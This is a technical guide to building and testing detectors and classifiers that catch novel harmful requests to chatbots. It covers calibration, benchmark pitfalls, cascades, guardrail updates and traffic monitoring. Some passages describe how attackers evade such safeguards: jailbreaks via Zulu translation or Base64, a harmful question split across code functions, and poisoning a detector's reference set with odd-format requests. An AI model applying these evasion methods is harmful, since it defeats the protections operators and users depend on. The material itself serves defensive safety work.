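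For the same reason, the guarantee does not cover recall. A detector that assigned scores at random would also flag 1% of familiar safe requests, but it would catch only 1% of the harmful ones. The value p is also not the probability that a request is safe.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, show how much recall can suffer, using language models to detect phishing and spam emails. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 1% and compared conformal p-values with a threshold tuned on validation data:

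| Source of the score | False positives, tuned threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, tuned threshold | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Because the prompted models produced only 10 or 11 distinct scores, many emails tied and few thresholds were possible. For GPT-4o, the choice was between false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1.5%. The conformal method used the stricter threshold, which cut recall by more than a third. Averaging three GPT-4o runs gave finer scores and a recall of 73.2%. The conformal method made little difference for BERT, whose scores were nearly continuous. An operator who adds a language model's stated uncertainty to the sum should check how many distinct values that uncertainty takes.

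Some prompted guardrails give a verdict but no score. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) points out that only the system prompt can then be adjusted, which is harder than adjusting a threshold because prompts have no natural order from lenient to strict.

The 1% guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so the true false-positive rate varies from one set to another. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes this variation. For continuous scores, the true rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of calibration scores, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 999 scores and α = 1%, this is Beta(10, 990), so the true rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets.

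*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) warns that a false-positive rate estimated from a single calibration set can be too low for this reason. A stricter cut-off can correct for this, and *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) searches for one that keeps the true rate below the target with a chosen probability. With 999 scores, flagging only requests with p ≤ 0.006 gives more than 90% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%. The system then flags an average of 0.6% of familiar safe requests, and the stricter cut-off lowers recall somewhat.

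The number of calibration scores, n, also limits how strict the threshold can be, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). A false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 scores, and 0.01% requires at least 9,999.

The counting argument fails if new safe requests come from a different source than the calibration scores. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. Leong found a related problem with an alarm that detects changes in a safety classifier's scores over time. Its false alarms rose 5.4-fold on mixed production traffic until Leong recalibrated it on representative data.

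Three mistakes make the mismatch worse. If the operator calibrates on the same examples used to fit the detector, their distances will be too small and the threshold too low. The threshold will also be too low if the calibration set contains only requests that the classifier allowed, because that leaves out the classifier's false alarms. The third mistake is keeping the old scores after changing the classifier, the detector or λ, since any of these changes makes them invalid.

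Even with a representative calibration set, the guarantee covers familiar safe requests as a whole, not each group of users. If 0.5% of the calibration requests are in Swahili, a system can flag nearly all safe Swahili requests and still flag only 1% of safe requests overall. To avoid this, an operator has to calibrate each language separately, with enough examples of each.

### One day of requests

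Harmful novel requests are likely to be rare, so even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. For example, a service might receive 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are novel and harmful, and the system catches 45% of those. Another 5,000 are harmless but in a language missing from the reference set, and the system treats them as it treated Swahili. The rest are familiar and safe. The example leaves out familiar harmful requests because the classifier can handle most of them alone.

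| Kind of request | Number | Flagged | Flagged after adding 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel and harmful | 100 | 45 | 45 |
| Harmless, missing language | 5,000 | 4,920 | 380 |
| Familiar and safe | 994,900 | 9,949 | 9,949 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 14,914 | 10,374 |
| Harmful share of flagged requests | | 0.30% | 0.43% |

A reviewer would have to read about 330 flagged requests to find a harmful one, or about 230 after the language fix. The assumed recall of 45% is also optimistic, since the combinations averaged at most 39.2% recall on the novel sets.

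The false alarms the novelty score adds are easier to judge against the extra harmful requests it catches. At the recall Feng and colleagues measured, the classifier alone would catch 31 of the 100 harmful requests, and adding Mahalanobis distance would raise this to 38. Before the language fix, those 7 extra catches come with 4,920 extra false alarms, or about 700 each. After the fix, they come with 380, or about 55 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request can do.

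Most of the remaining false alarms come from familiar requests, so reducing false alarms in more languages can't help much. For one in ten flagged requests to be harmful, the system could raise at most 405 false alarms alongside its 45 correct flags, a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. Recall would be lower at such a strict threshold, and Feng and colleagues found that novelty scores help less even at a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

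An operator can also control the share of flags that are wrong. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values in a batch, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kq/m, and flags the k requests with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this keeps the expected share of familiar requests among those flagged at or below q. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses a related method to combine several novelty scores for the same input.

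In this setting, the procedure counts a harmless request in a new language as a correct flag, so it limits mistakes about novelty but not about harm. It also needs a large calibration set. To catch all 100 harmful requests while flagging no more than 100 familiar ones, the cut-off would have to be 200 × 0.5/1,000,000 = 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 calibration scores.

A second check on the flagged requests is more promising. *Agentic Security* (2026) shows that if two stages make independent errors, their recalls multiply, and so do their false-positive rates. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the harmful requests it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It would reduce the 10,374 flags to about 250, of which about 40 (16%) would be harmful. But two stages built on the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and if all their failures overlap, the second adds nothing.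 The requests flagged for novelty are mostly ones that the first classifier labelled safe, so the second check needs a different model or a different source of information.

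## Test whether the detector finds novelty

A detector can do well on a test without responding to what makes a request new. The novel requests may simply be longer than the familiar ones, or come from a website with its own formatting. Four tests, run in this order, rule out the likeliest false explanations of a good result:

1. *Hold out a whole harm category.* Remove every burglary request, for example, from the classifier's training data and from the data for fitting and tuning the detector, then test on burglary requests. A good result then can't come from having seen examples of burglary.
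2. *Hold out a whole dataset.* Remove everything from one source, then check whether the detector scores that source's harmful requests above its harmless ones. If both have the same formatting and style, recognising the source doesn't help.
3. *Add harmless novel requests.* Include new topics, formats and languages, and count how many the detector flags. This rules out a detector that catches new harms only because it flags everything unfamiliar.
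4. *Compare with trivial baselines.* Run the same tests with rules that use only length, language or source. If one of these rules does as well as the detector, the test can't show that the detector does anything more.

The table gives invented results for three detectors and one baseline. In this example, the burglary requests are longer than the safe requests in the same dataset. Harmful requests are the positive class for AUROC, and each threshold flags 1% of familiar safe requests.

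| Score | Held-out category, AUROC | Held-out dataset, AUROC | Harmless novel requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.94 | 0.55 | 3% |
| Detector B | 0.91 | 0.85 | 92% |
| Detector C | 0.83 | 0.80 | 9% |
| Length alone | 0.93 | 0.52 | 4% |

Detector A has the highest AUROC on the first test, but it is probably measuring length or something related to it. Length alone does almost as well on that test, and both fall close to chance on the held-out dataset. Detector B passes the first two tests but flags nearly every knitting pattern and Swahili greeting. Detector C is the only one of the three that would suit a general chatbot, even though it has the lowest AUROC on the first test.

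### Remove the category everywhere

A held-out category tests whether the detector finds novelty only if no examples of it remain in the data used to build the classifier or the detector. The document benchmark that Balachandran corrected did not meet this condition. The model sorted scanned documents into classes, and the detector measured how the model's representation of a document changed when parts of the model were switched off. The benchmark wrongly counted memos as novel, although they were in both the model's training data and the detector's reference set.

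The reference set contained memos, so the detector ranked memos as more familiar than other documents, and AUROC was only 0.326. Balachandran raised it to 0.911 by deleting memos from the training data and the reference set, then retraining the model.

An AUROC far below 0.5 is at least a sign that something is wrong. But with the same mistake, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.555 and nearest neighbours scored 0.634, which look like ordinary weak results. After the correction, they scored 0.937 and 0.924.

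Balachandran proposes a check for this mistake that doesn't require retraining the model. It compares the distance scores with a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of the supposedly novel class. The check raises an alarm if the linear classifier's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the best distance score's is below 0.65. In experiments on images, it caught 18 of 20 deliberate mistakes and raised one false alarm in 32 correct set-ups. The false alarm came from a pair of datasets that are hard to tell apart even when the set-up is correct.

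Refitting the detector without the suspect class raised the best distance score's AUROC from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00. This shows only that the reference set had contained the class. The model was still trained on that class, so a full test requires retraining it without the class.

Categories of requests have less clear boundaries than categories of memos. A dataset might contain some burglary requests labelled "theft" and others mislabelled as safe. Before trusting the test, an operator should search the remaining data for burglary requests under any label, much as Feng and colleagues searched samples of MOOD's training data.

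### Hold out the dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much ordinary testing overstates performance on new data. The study used probes, small classifiers that read another model's activations. Its 18 public datasets contain about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. The malicious samples include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and instructions hidden in emails or other outside text.

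Ordinary five-fold cross-validation divides all the samples into five parts at random, trains on four parts and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has served as the test set. Training and test data therefore come from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. These are the AUROCs for the two procedures, with malicious samples as the target:

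| Model that supplied the activations | Cross-validation | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Cross-validation makes the four probes look equally good. Leaving out whole datasets lowers AUROC by about 8 to 17 points and shows that the Qwen probes generalise much worse than the others.

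Results also varied widely between datasets. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, when each dataset was held out of training in turn. On another dataset, in which half the samples were malicious, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other samples from that dataset and 69.1% when it didn't.

Some of the fall in AUROC may come from how Fomin calculated it. The leave-one-dataset-out figure pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, one for each held-out dataset, with two merged datasets counted as one. If one probe gives generally higher scores than the others, the pooled AUROC can fall even though every probe ranks its own test set well. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, and it doesn't depend on comparing scores from different probes.

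**How a probe can learn the source.** In this collection, a sample's source often predicts its label. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious samples, and five contain only harmless ones. Based on the proportions Fomin lists, always guessing each source's more common label would be right about 90% of the time. A probe can therefore do well in cross-validation by learning that text laid out like an office email is harmless, but that doesn't help with a dataset it has never seen.

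Fomin trained another classifier to identify each sample's dataset from its activations. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 14% for always guessing the largest dataset. Accuracy rose to 96.6% when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any given text.

This shows that information about the source is available, but not that the probes use it. Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight in the probe depends on any single dataset:

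retention = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of (weight when dataset *i* is left out) / (weight with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2 with all the datasets and 0.2 with one left out, its retention is 0.1. Fomin uses the term "shortcuts" for features with low retention. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 on Llama and 44% on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the 0.5 cut-off, and range from 14% to 56% as it moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

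Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. In another experiment, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the raw activations that best identify the dataset. Accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The directions that identify the dataset seem to also contain some information about harm, which may be why none of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

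Distance scores have the same problem. Fomin tried a version of the class-prototype method that compares a sample's Mahalanobis distances to the malicious and harmless averages. It was 76.0% accurate on held-out datasets, compared with 81.8% for the Llama probe.

**Both holdouts are necessary.** Leaving out a dataset doesn't ensure that its harms are new to the probe. When Fomin held out HarmBench alone, the probe still trained on AdvBench, which contains similar requests. When Fomin held out both datasets, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and hidden instructions, holding out the whole type of attack lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point compared with holding out each dataset separately. Fomin's categories are mostly types of attack, so these results don't show how well probes generalise between subjects such as burglary and fraud.

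Held-out data can also re-enter training when datasets contain the same text. Fomin found that 10.5% of samples were exact duplicates across datasets, all with harmless content. Such duplicates can make the false-positive rate look lower than it would be on new requests, so an operator should remove them before testing.

Many datasets contain only harmful requests, so they have no harmless ones to rank them against. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) rank the harmful samples from each held-out dataset against one shared pool of harmless samples. This gives an AUROC for every dataset that contains harmful samples, but a detector that reacts to unfamiliar formatting could still score well. Ranking against harmless requests from the held-out source, where they exist, is a stricter test.

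### Add harmless novel requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a much larger fall in performance than Fomin did. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful dataset, so a request's source always determined its label. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on familiar data, but caught between 0% and 43% of the requests in two unseen harmful datasets.

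A badly placed threshold can't explain all of this. One probe flagged about 10% of the prompts in an unseen harmless dataset and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench, so it was more likely to flag these harmless prompts than the harmful ones.

Wang and colleagues used harmless requests to test what the probes had learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request while keeping its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these altered requests. When GPT-4o rephrased the altered requests from two of the datasets, the probes flagged at most 17%.

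The probes seem to have learned how harmful datasets phrase their requests. But some replacements may have been close to nonsense, because the instructions to GPT-4o suggested changes such as "launder money" to "lauder clothes". Such odd wording could have contributed to the false alarms, and the rephrasing may have removed it.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the XSTest questions, such as how to kill a Python process, which are harmless but contain alarming words. The Swahili conversations in MOOD test for a different weakness, because their words are harmless and only the language is new. An operator should test each kind of harmless novelty and report the results separately, because a detector can have a low average false-alarm rate and still flag one kind almost every time.

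### Compare with trivial baselines

The length baseline is the easiest to run. It ranks requests by word count, once with the longest first and once with the shortest first, because novel requests could be longer or shorter than familiar ones. A language baseline flags every request in a language missing from the reference set. A source baseline guesses where each request came from and gives it that source's more common label.

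These baselines would help interpret results such as T3's on offensive posts, where the safe examples were mostly instructions to an assistant. Feng and colleagues ran this kind of check on their test sets and report that length and complexity don't trivially separate those sets from familiar conversations.

Word counts are a stronger baseline. Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which use only how often words and short phrases appear in harmful and harmless text. On familiar data, their accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%. This doesn't prove that the probes relied on the same words, since a classifier that recognised harmful meaning would also do well on this test. But a better method could usually score only slightly higher.

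The baseline for a change to an existing detector can be a meaningless version of the same change. David and Fomin added a short instruction after each request, asking the model to classify the request as malicious or benign, and then read the activations at the end of the instruction. They compared this with other added text on nine held-out datasets. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, relative to adding nothing:

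| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +2.7 |
| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +3.2 |

On Gemma, a sentence about the ocean improved the probe about 40% as much as the real instruction did. The meaningless labels A and B produced most of the real instruction's gain on both models. These comparisons suggest that most of the improvement did not depend on the instruction mentioning malice.

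An average can hide a serious failure. In the same study, asking Llama to read the message carefully lowered average AUROC by only 0.4 percentage points, but AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.63 on one dataset while improving on some others.

### When the training data are secret

All of these tests require the researcher to know the classifier's training data. Developers of commercial classifiers rarely publish all of theirs, so an outsider can't tell whether a request is new to the classifier. The classifier may catch a request because it generalised or because it was trained on something almost identical, and it may miss one because the request is unfamiliar or just difficult.

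A test set written after the classifier's release avoids exact copies of training requests, but the training data may still contain similar ones. Inferring novelty from performance can also give the wrong answer. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the company Protect AI had an F1 score of 1.000 on a test that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 prompts that the paper describes as unseen.

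The paper takes this as evidence of memorisation, but the detector may have failed because its developers built it to find attacks such as hidden instructions. JBB-Behaviors consists of plain harmful requests and harmless counterparts, and the detector might miss plain harmful requests even if they weren't new. When Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector, it caught 74% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a password, but none of the plain harmful requests.

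The drop in accuracy Young found between public and newly written prompts is also hard to interpret, partly because the two sets had different proportions of harmless prompts. At least 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that let everything through would be right on at least 38% of the public prompts but only 7% of the new ones.

MOOD's restricted training set solves part of the problem, because Feng and colleagues know which harms it leaves out and the test remains usable after commercial developers add those harms to their own training data. But the underlying language models had probably encountered some of the same harms in pretraining. Feng and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour counts as harmful mainly after pretraining. The near-zero recall on some test sets supports this, but pretraining could still have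 contributed to the better recall on others. A restricted set also can't show which harms are new to a particular commercial classifier.

An operator who buys a classifier still chooses the novelty detector's reference set, and so controls what is new to the detector. Leaving a category of requests out of that set tests whether the detector flags them as new. The operator can then take the harmful requests that the classifier missed and count how many the detector flags. This measures whether the detector helps, and the operator doesn't have to guess what the classifier was trained on.

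People who know of a detector can try to make harmful requests look ordinary, so scores on fixed test sets overstate the protection it gives.

### A checklist for published claims

These questions help to judge a claim that a detector recognises unfamiliar harmful requests:

- Does the target class consist of harmful requests or of all novel ones?
- Did the researchers remove the held-out category from the classifier's training, the reference set and the data for tuning? If they couldn't retrain the classifier, the result covers only the detector.
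- Did they hold out whole datasets as well as categories? A random split of the same datasets lets a detector rely on the source.
- Do the harmful and harmless test requests come from the same sources? If they don't, style alone may separate them.
- How many harmless novel requests did the detector flag, at the same threshold that produced the reported recall?
- How well did length, language, source and word counts do on the same test?
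- Does the paper report each category and dataset separately? The worst result is often more informative than the average.
- Does the paper report recall at a false-positive rate that an operator could accept, as well as AUROC?
- Did each test include enough harmful requests to keep the margin of error small?
- If the classifier's training data are secret, what evidence supports the claim that the test requests were new to it?

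## Handle flagged requests and update the classifier

Refusing every flagged request is simple but hard to justify for most harms. In the earlier example of one day's requests, it would mean refusing about 230 harmless requests for each harmful one. That makes sense only if one harmful answer does more damage than 230 wrong refusals.

The other responses do less harm when a flag is wrong, but they can let a harmful request through. In this table, a miss is a harmful request that was flagged but still got useful help.

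| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Reasonable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The user gets no help | None at first, but an attacker learns to try other wording | Severe, irreversible harms, such as biological weapons |
| Answer with restrictions | A less useful answer | General information may still help the user do harm | Harms that depend on detail, such as burglary |
| Send to a stronger classifier | A short delay and more computing | A full harmful answer if this classifier also errs | Most harms |
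| Send to human review | A long delay, staff time and some loss of privacy | A full harmful answer if the reviewer errs or the answer went out first | Rare, serious cases that the classifiers can't settle |
| Only log | Storage and some loss of privacy | A full harmful answer every time | Minor harms such as spam, or a detector on trial |

A restricted answer to the burglary request might suggest phoning the neighbour but leave out how to open the lock. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra answers unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses harmless ones less often.

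The best default is to send flagged requests to a stronger classifier, as in the cascades described earlier. Anthropic's previous filter against help with weapons refused 0.38% of production traffic, nearly eight times the share that Cunningham and colleagues' cascade flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the cascade uses about 1% extra compute.

Judging the answer along with the request can also help. For example, an attacker can scatter a harmful question across several functions in a computer program and ask the chatbot to put it back together. The request looks like ordinary code, but the answer may reveal its purpose. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced a classifier that read only requests with one that also read the answer as the chatbot wrote it, serious successful attacks fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts. These rates are based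 on only 13 and 2 successes, and the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a cascade for subjects such as biology and self-harm. Small classifiers pick out relevant content, and a slower model, Safety Reasoner, examines it. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, but part of a harmful answer could then appear before OpenAI intervenes. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing.

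### Judge a new category from a written policy

A stronger classifier trained on similar examples may miss the same new harms. A model that reads a written policy at run time can avoid this problem. Traditional classifiers have to infer the rules from labelled examples, but gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy and the text to judge as two inputs, then writes its reasoning and a verdict. An operator who had noticed the fake café reviews could add this rule the same day:

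*Unsafe: requests for reviews by customers who don't exist. Safe: requests for help with reviews of real visits.*

The model can connect "invented diners" with "customers who don't exist" without labelled examples of fake reviews, because it learned what these phrases mean in pretraining. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) also trained models to apply policies that users write.

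Such a model can still misjudge a request for several reasons:

- *The policy has a gap.* Nobody writes a specific rule for a harm they haven't noticed, and a general rule against deception leaves much to the model's judgement.
- *The model applies the policy wrongly.* In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model matched the correct labels for every policy at once on 46.3% of texts. This is a strict measure. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only 48% of the time. But OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.
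- *The model relies on its own idea of harm.* *SingGuard* (2026) reports that training a model to follow changing policies raised its policy-following accuracy from 65% to 74%. Part of the difficulty is learning to pass content that seems risky but that the current policy allows.
- *The model runs out of room to reason.* Leong found that OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens. Software that reads an empty reply as a default score can then pass a harmful request, so an operator should treat empty replies as errors.
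- *The model is weaker in some languages.* On a general knowledge test at medium reasoning effort, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 84.7% in Spanish, 70.5% in Swahili and 58.3% in Yoruba. OpenAI didn't test classification in these languages, but it would be surprising if the gap disappeared there.

Policy-reading models can also be slow, which is another reason to use them only on flagged requests. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a set-up that queries one such model ten times for each social-media post, once for each category of harm.

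### Follow one group through an update

A policy rule is a quick fix, but an operator will usually want the classifier to learn the new harm as well. Suppose that the detector flags 80 requests about restaurant reviews in one week. The update could go as follows:

1. *Group the flags.* The operator clusters the week's flags by their representations, which puts the 80 requests together. A reviewer who saw only one of them might dismiss it as odd.
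2. *Label them.* Two people independently compare each request with the policy. They agree that 48 ask for invented reviews and 26 ask for help with genuine ones. They disagree about the other 6, which stay out of the update until someone clarifies the policy.
3. *Hold some back.* The operator saves 12 harmful and 6 harmless requests for testing. All requests from one account go on the same side of the split, since they may be near-copies.
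4. *Retrain the classifier.* The operator adds the other 36 harmful and 20 harmless requests to the old training data. Without the harmless ones, the classifier could learn that the word "review" is a sign of harm.
5. *Update the reference set.* The 20 harmless requests also go into the reference set, so that genuine questions about reviews stop raising alarms.
6. *Recalibrate.* Retraining makes the old scores invalid, so the operator refits the detector if it uses the classifier's hidden layers, then sets a new threshold on held-out safe requests.
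7. *Retest.* The new system has to handle the 18 saved requests, the old harmful requests and harmless requests in every language the product serves. If recall on old harms falls by more than a limit set in advance, the operator keeps the old version.

It is safer to release the updated reference set only after the new classifier catches the fake reviews. As with Swahili, adding harmless examples also makes similar harmful requests stand out less, so the only check that had caught them could stop working.

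The saved requests are only a rough check on the new classifier. If it catches 11 of the 12 harmful ones, its true recall on such requests could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to almost 100%.

### What AdaptiveGuard automates

After testing LlamaGuard-8B, Yang and colleagues built AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that automates detection and retraining. It is a version of GPT-2, a small language model with 137 million parameters. They trained it to label prompts safe or unsafe, using 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all under 100 characters long.

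Training also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts as stand-ins for novel requests, a form of outlier exposure. These prompts affected only an extra loss based on energy, E:

extra loss = average of max(0, E − a)² over familiar prompts + average of max(0, b − E)² over jailbreaks

The loss pushes the energy of familiar prompts below *a* and that of jailbreaks above *b*. For example, if *a* = −6 and *b* = −2, a familiar prompt with energy −7 adds nothing to the loss, while a jailbreak with energy −5 adds 9. This loss and the usual classification loss each made up half of the total loss.

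The extra loss uses energy, but the finished system detects novelty with Mahalanobis distance, which worked better in the tests. It flags a prompt if the prompt's distance to the nearer class mean exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances.

For the main test, Yang and colleagues rewrote 1,050 unsafe prompts using ten kinds of jailbreak and mixed them with 954 familiar prompts. The detector had a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 95.5%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 33 familiar prompts (3.5%), even though only 1% of the training prompts exceeded the threshold. One likely reason is that they set the threshold on the same prompts they used to fit the detector. Precision also depends on how common jailbreaks are. If only one request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the detector's precision would be below 3%.

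The test doesn't establish that the detector recognises entirely new attacks. The detector had already learned from thousands of jailbreaks, and Yang and colleagues report no check for overlap between those and the ten kinds in the test. Length could also have helped it identify jailbreaks, because some jailbreak templates are far longer than 100 characters. They don't report how well length alone would have worked.

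**Updates.** AdaptiveGuard learns from flagged prompts through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries. Yang and colleagues chose a setting that makes B 768 by 32 and A 32 by 768, so training adjusts only 49,152 numbers, about 8% as many.

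After each update on one flagged jailbreak, the researchers measured how many of 50 other jailbreaks of the same kind the guardrail blocked. AdaptiveGuard reached its best result after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard, though the range was 2 to 38. Simple templates took less time to learn than translation into Zulu or encoding in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits.

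The updates had little effect on how well the guardrail classified familiar prompts. Its F1 score on these prompts varied by at most 0.4 points during the updates and had a median of 85% afterwards. When Yang and colleagues changed all the weights instead, F1 was 80%.

The method has no labelling step. The researchers made every update prompt by rewriting an unsafe prompt, so they knew in advance that it was unsafe. They also used only the 992 jailbreaks that the detector had correctly flagged, which kept its false alarms out of the updates. In a real product, the detector would also flag harmless requests, and training on every flagged request as "unsafe" would teach the guardrail to refuse requests that are unfamiliar but harmless. This risk is clearest for Zulu. Every Zulu prompt in the experiment was an attack, so the experiment could not test whether the guardrail had learned to block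 the language itself.

The reported scores would hardly reveal this problem. Of the 954 familiar prompts, 640 were unsafe, so a guardrail that labelled every prompt unsafe would block every jailbreak and have an F1 score of 80.3%, if "unsafe" is the target class. Changing all the weights gave almost the same result, with a median of 100% of jailbreaks blocked and an F1 score of 80.0%. This doesn't prove that the guardrail was blocking everything, but the share of safe prompts it blocked would have shown whether it was.

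### What goes wrong

Mislabelled examples matter more in a small update than in the original training. If an update adds 50 examples of a new harm and five are mislabelled, 10% of the classifier's training examples for that harm are wrong. Honest reviewers will make some of these mistakes, and attackers can try to cause others. An attacker could send hundreds of harmless requests in an odd format, wait for the operator to add that format to the reference set, and then send harmful requests in the same format. Limiting how many examples each account can contribute makes this harder, but an attacker can open many accounts.

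Updates can also make a classifier worse at recognising old harms. AdaptiveGuard's stable F1 score is encouraging, but it covers only the original kinds of prompt. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues trained one model on ten attacks in turn and tested it on each attack after it had learned that attack. They did not retest all ten at the end, so the results don't show whether the model could still recognise the first attack after learning the tenth. Mixing old examples into every update is a common way to prevent this kind of loss, and retesting on old attacks shows whether it worked.

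Reviewers may not have time to read every flagged request. At three minutes per request, the 10,374 flags in the one-day example would take 65 people an eight-hour day. Reading a sample from each group saves time but can miss rare harms. If 5 requests in a group of 500 are harmful, a random sample of 20 misses all five about 82% of the time.

A detector can keep flagging requests in rare languages because its reference set contains few like them. Few reviewers can read those requests, so hardly any are added to the set as harmless. Twenty harmless examples nearly ended the false alarms on Swahili in MOOD, but someone first has to confirm that the examples are harmless. Until then, an operator can send the flagged requests to a model that handles the language well instead of refusing them, and should track refusals separately for each language.

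### Monitor all the traffic as well

Some changes show up only across many requests. Leong's monitor uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare a safety classifier's 100 or 200 most recent scores with a fixed reference sample. The statistic is the largest gap between the two samples in the share of scores at or below any given value. If 95% of reference scores but only 70% of recent scores are at or below 0.5, the statistic is at least 0.25.

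With a window of 100, the monitor detected 86.8% of simulated changes, on average about 40 requests after they began. But most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which should change the scores a lot. A surge of fake café reviews would barely change them if the classifier scored the reviews like safe requests. Running the same test on novelty scores could help, but if only 2% of recent requests are fake reviews, they can't change the test statistic by more than about 0.02.

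Grouping the traffic by content can reveal smaller changes. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built for this purpose:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. An embedding model turns the summaries into representations, and a clustering algorithm groups them.
3. Another language model writes a title and description for each group.
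4. Analysts browse the groups, which the system arranges from broad to specific.

On 19,476 invented conversations, Clio recovered the correct categories with 94% accuracy. Running it on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found a network of accounts being used to request search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that examined each one separately would probably not have flagged them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected harms, both after releasing a model that could operate a computer and before the 2024 US elections.

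Clio also exposed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for groups where these ratings disagreed with the classifiers. The classifiers often flagged harmless job application advice and Dungeons & Dragons character statistics, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Groups like these could be used directly to update a classifier. But Clio can't find a single dangerous request that resembles no others, which a novelty score is meant to catch. Anthropic also didn't take automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

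Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research teams each used it to study roughly 250,000 conversations. When the system finds groups of conversations that break the rules, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safeguards team. Researchers see only the groups, so they can't easily tell when Claude has sorted conversations wrongly.

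### Protect the people whose requests are reviewed

Reviewers of flagged requests read what people wrote, which may include medical, financial or business details. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that employees get no access to raw conversations for general research. Tamkin and colleagues explain that safety runs, by contrast, omit the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

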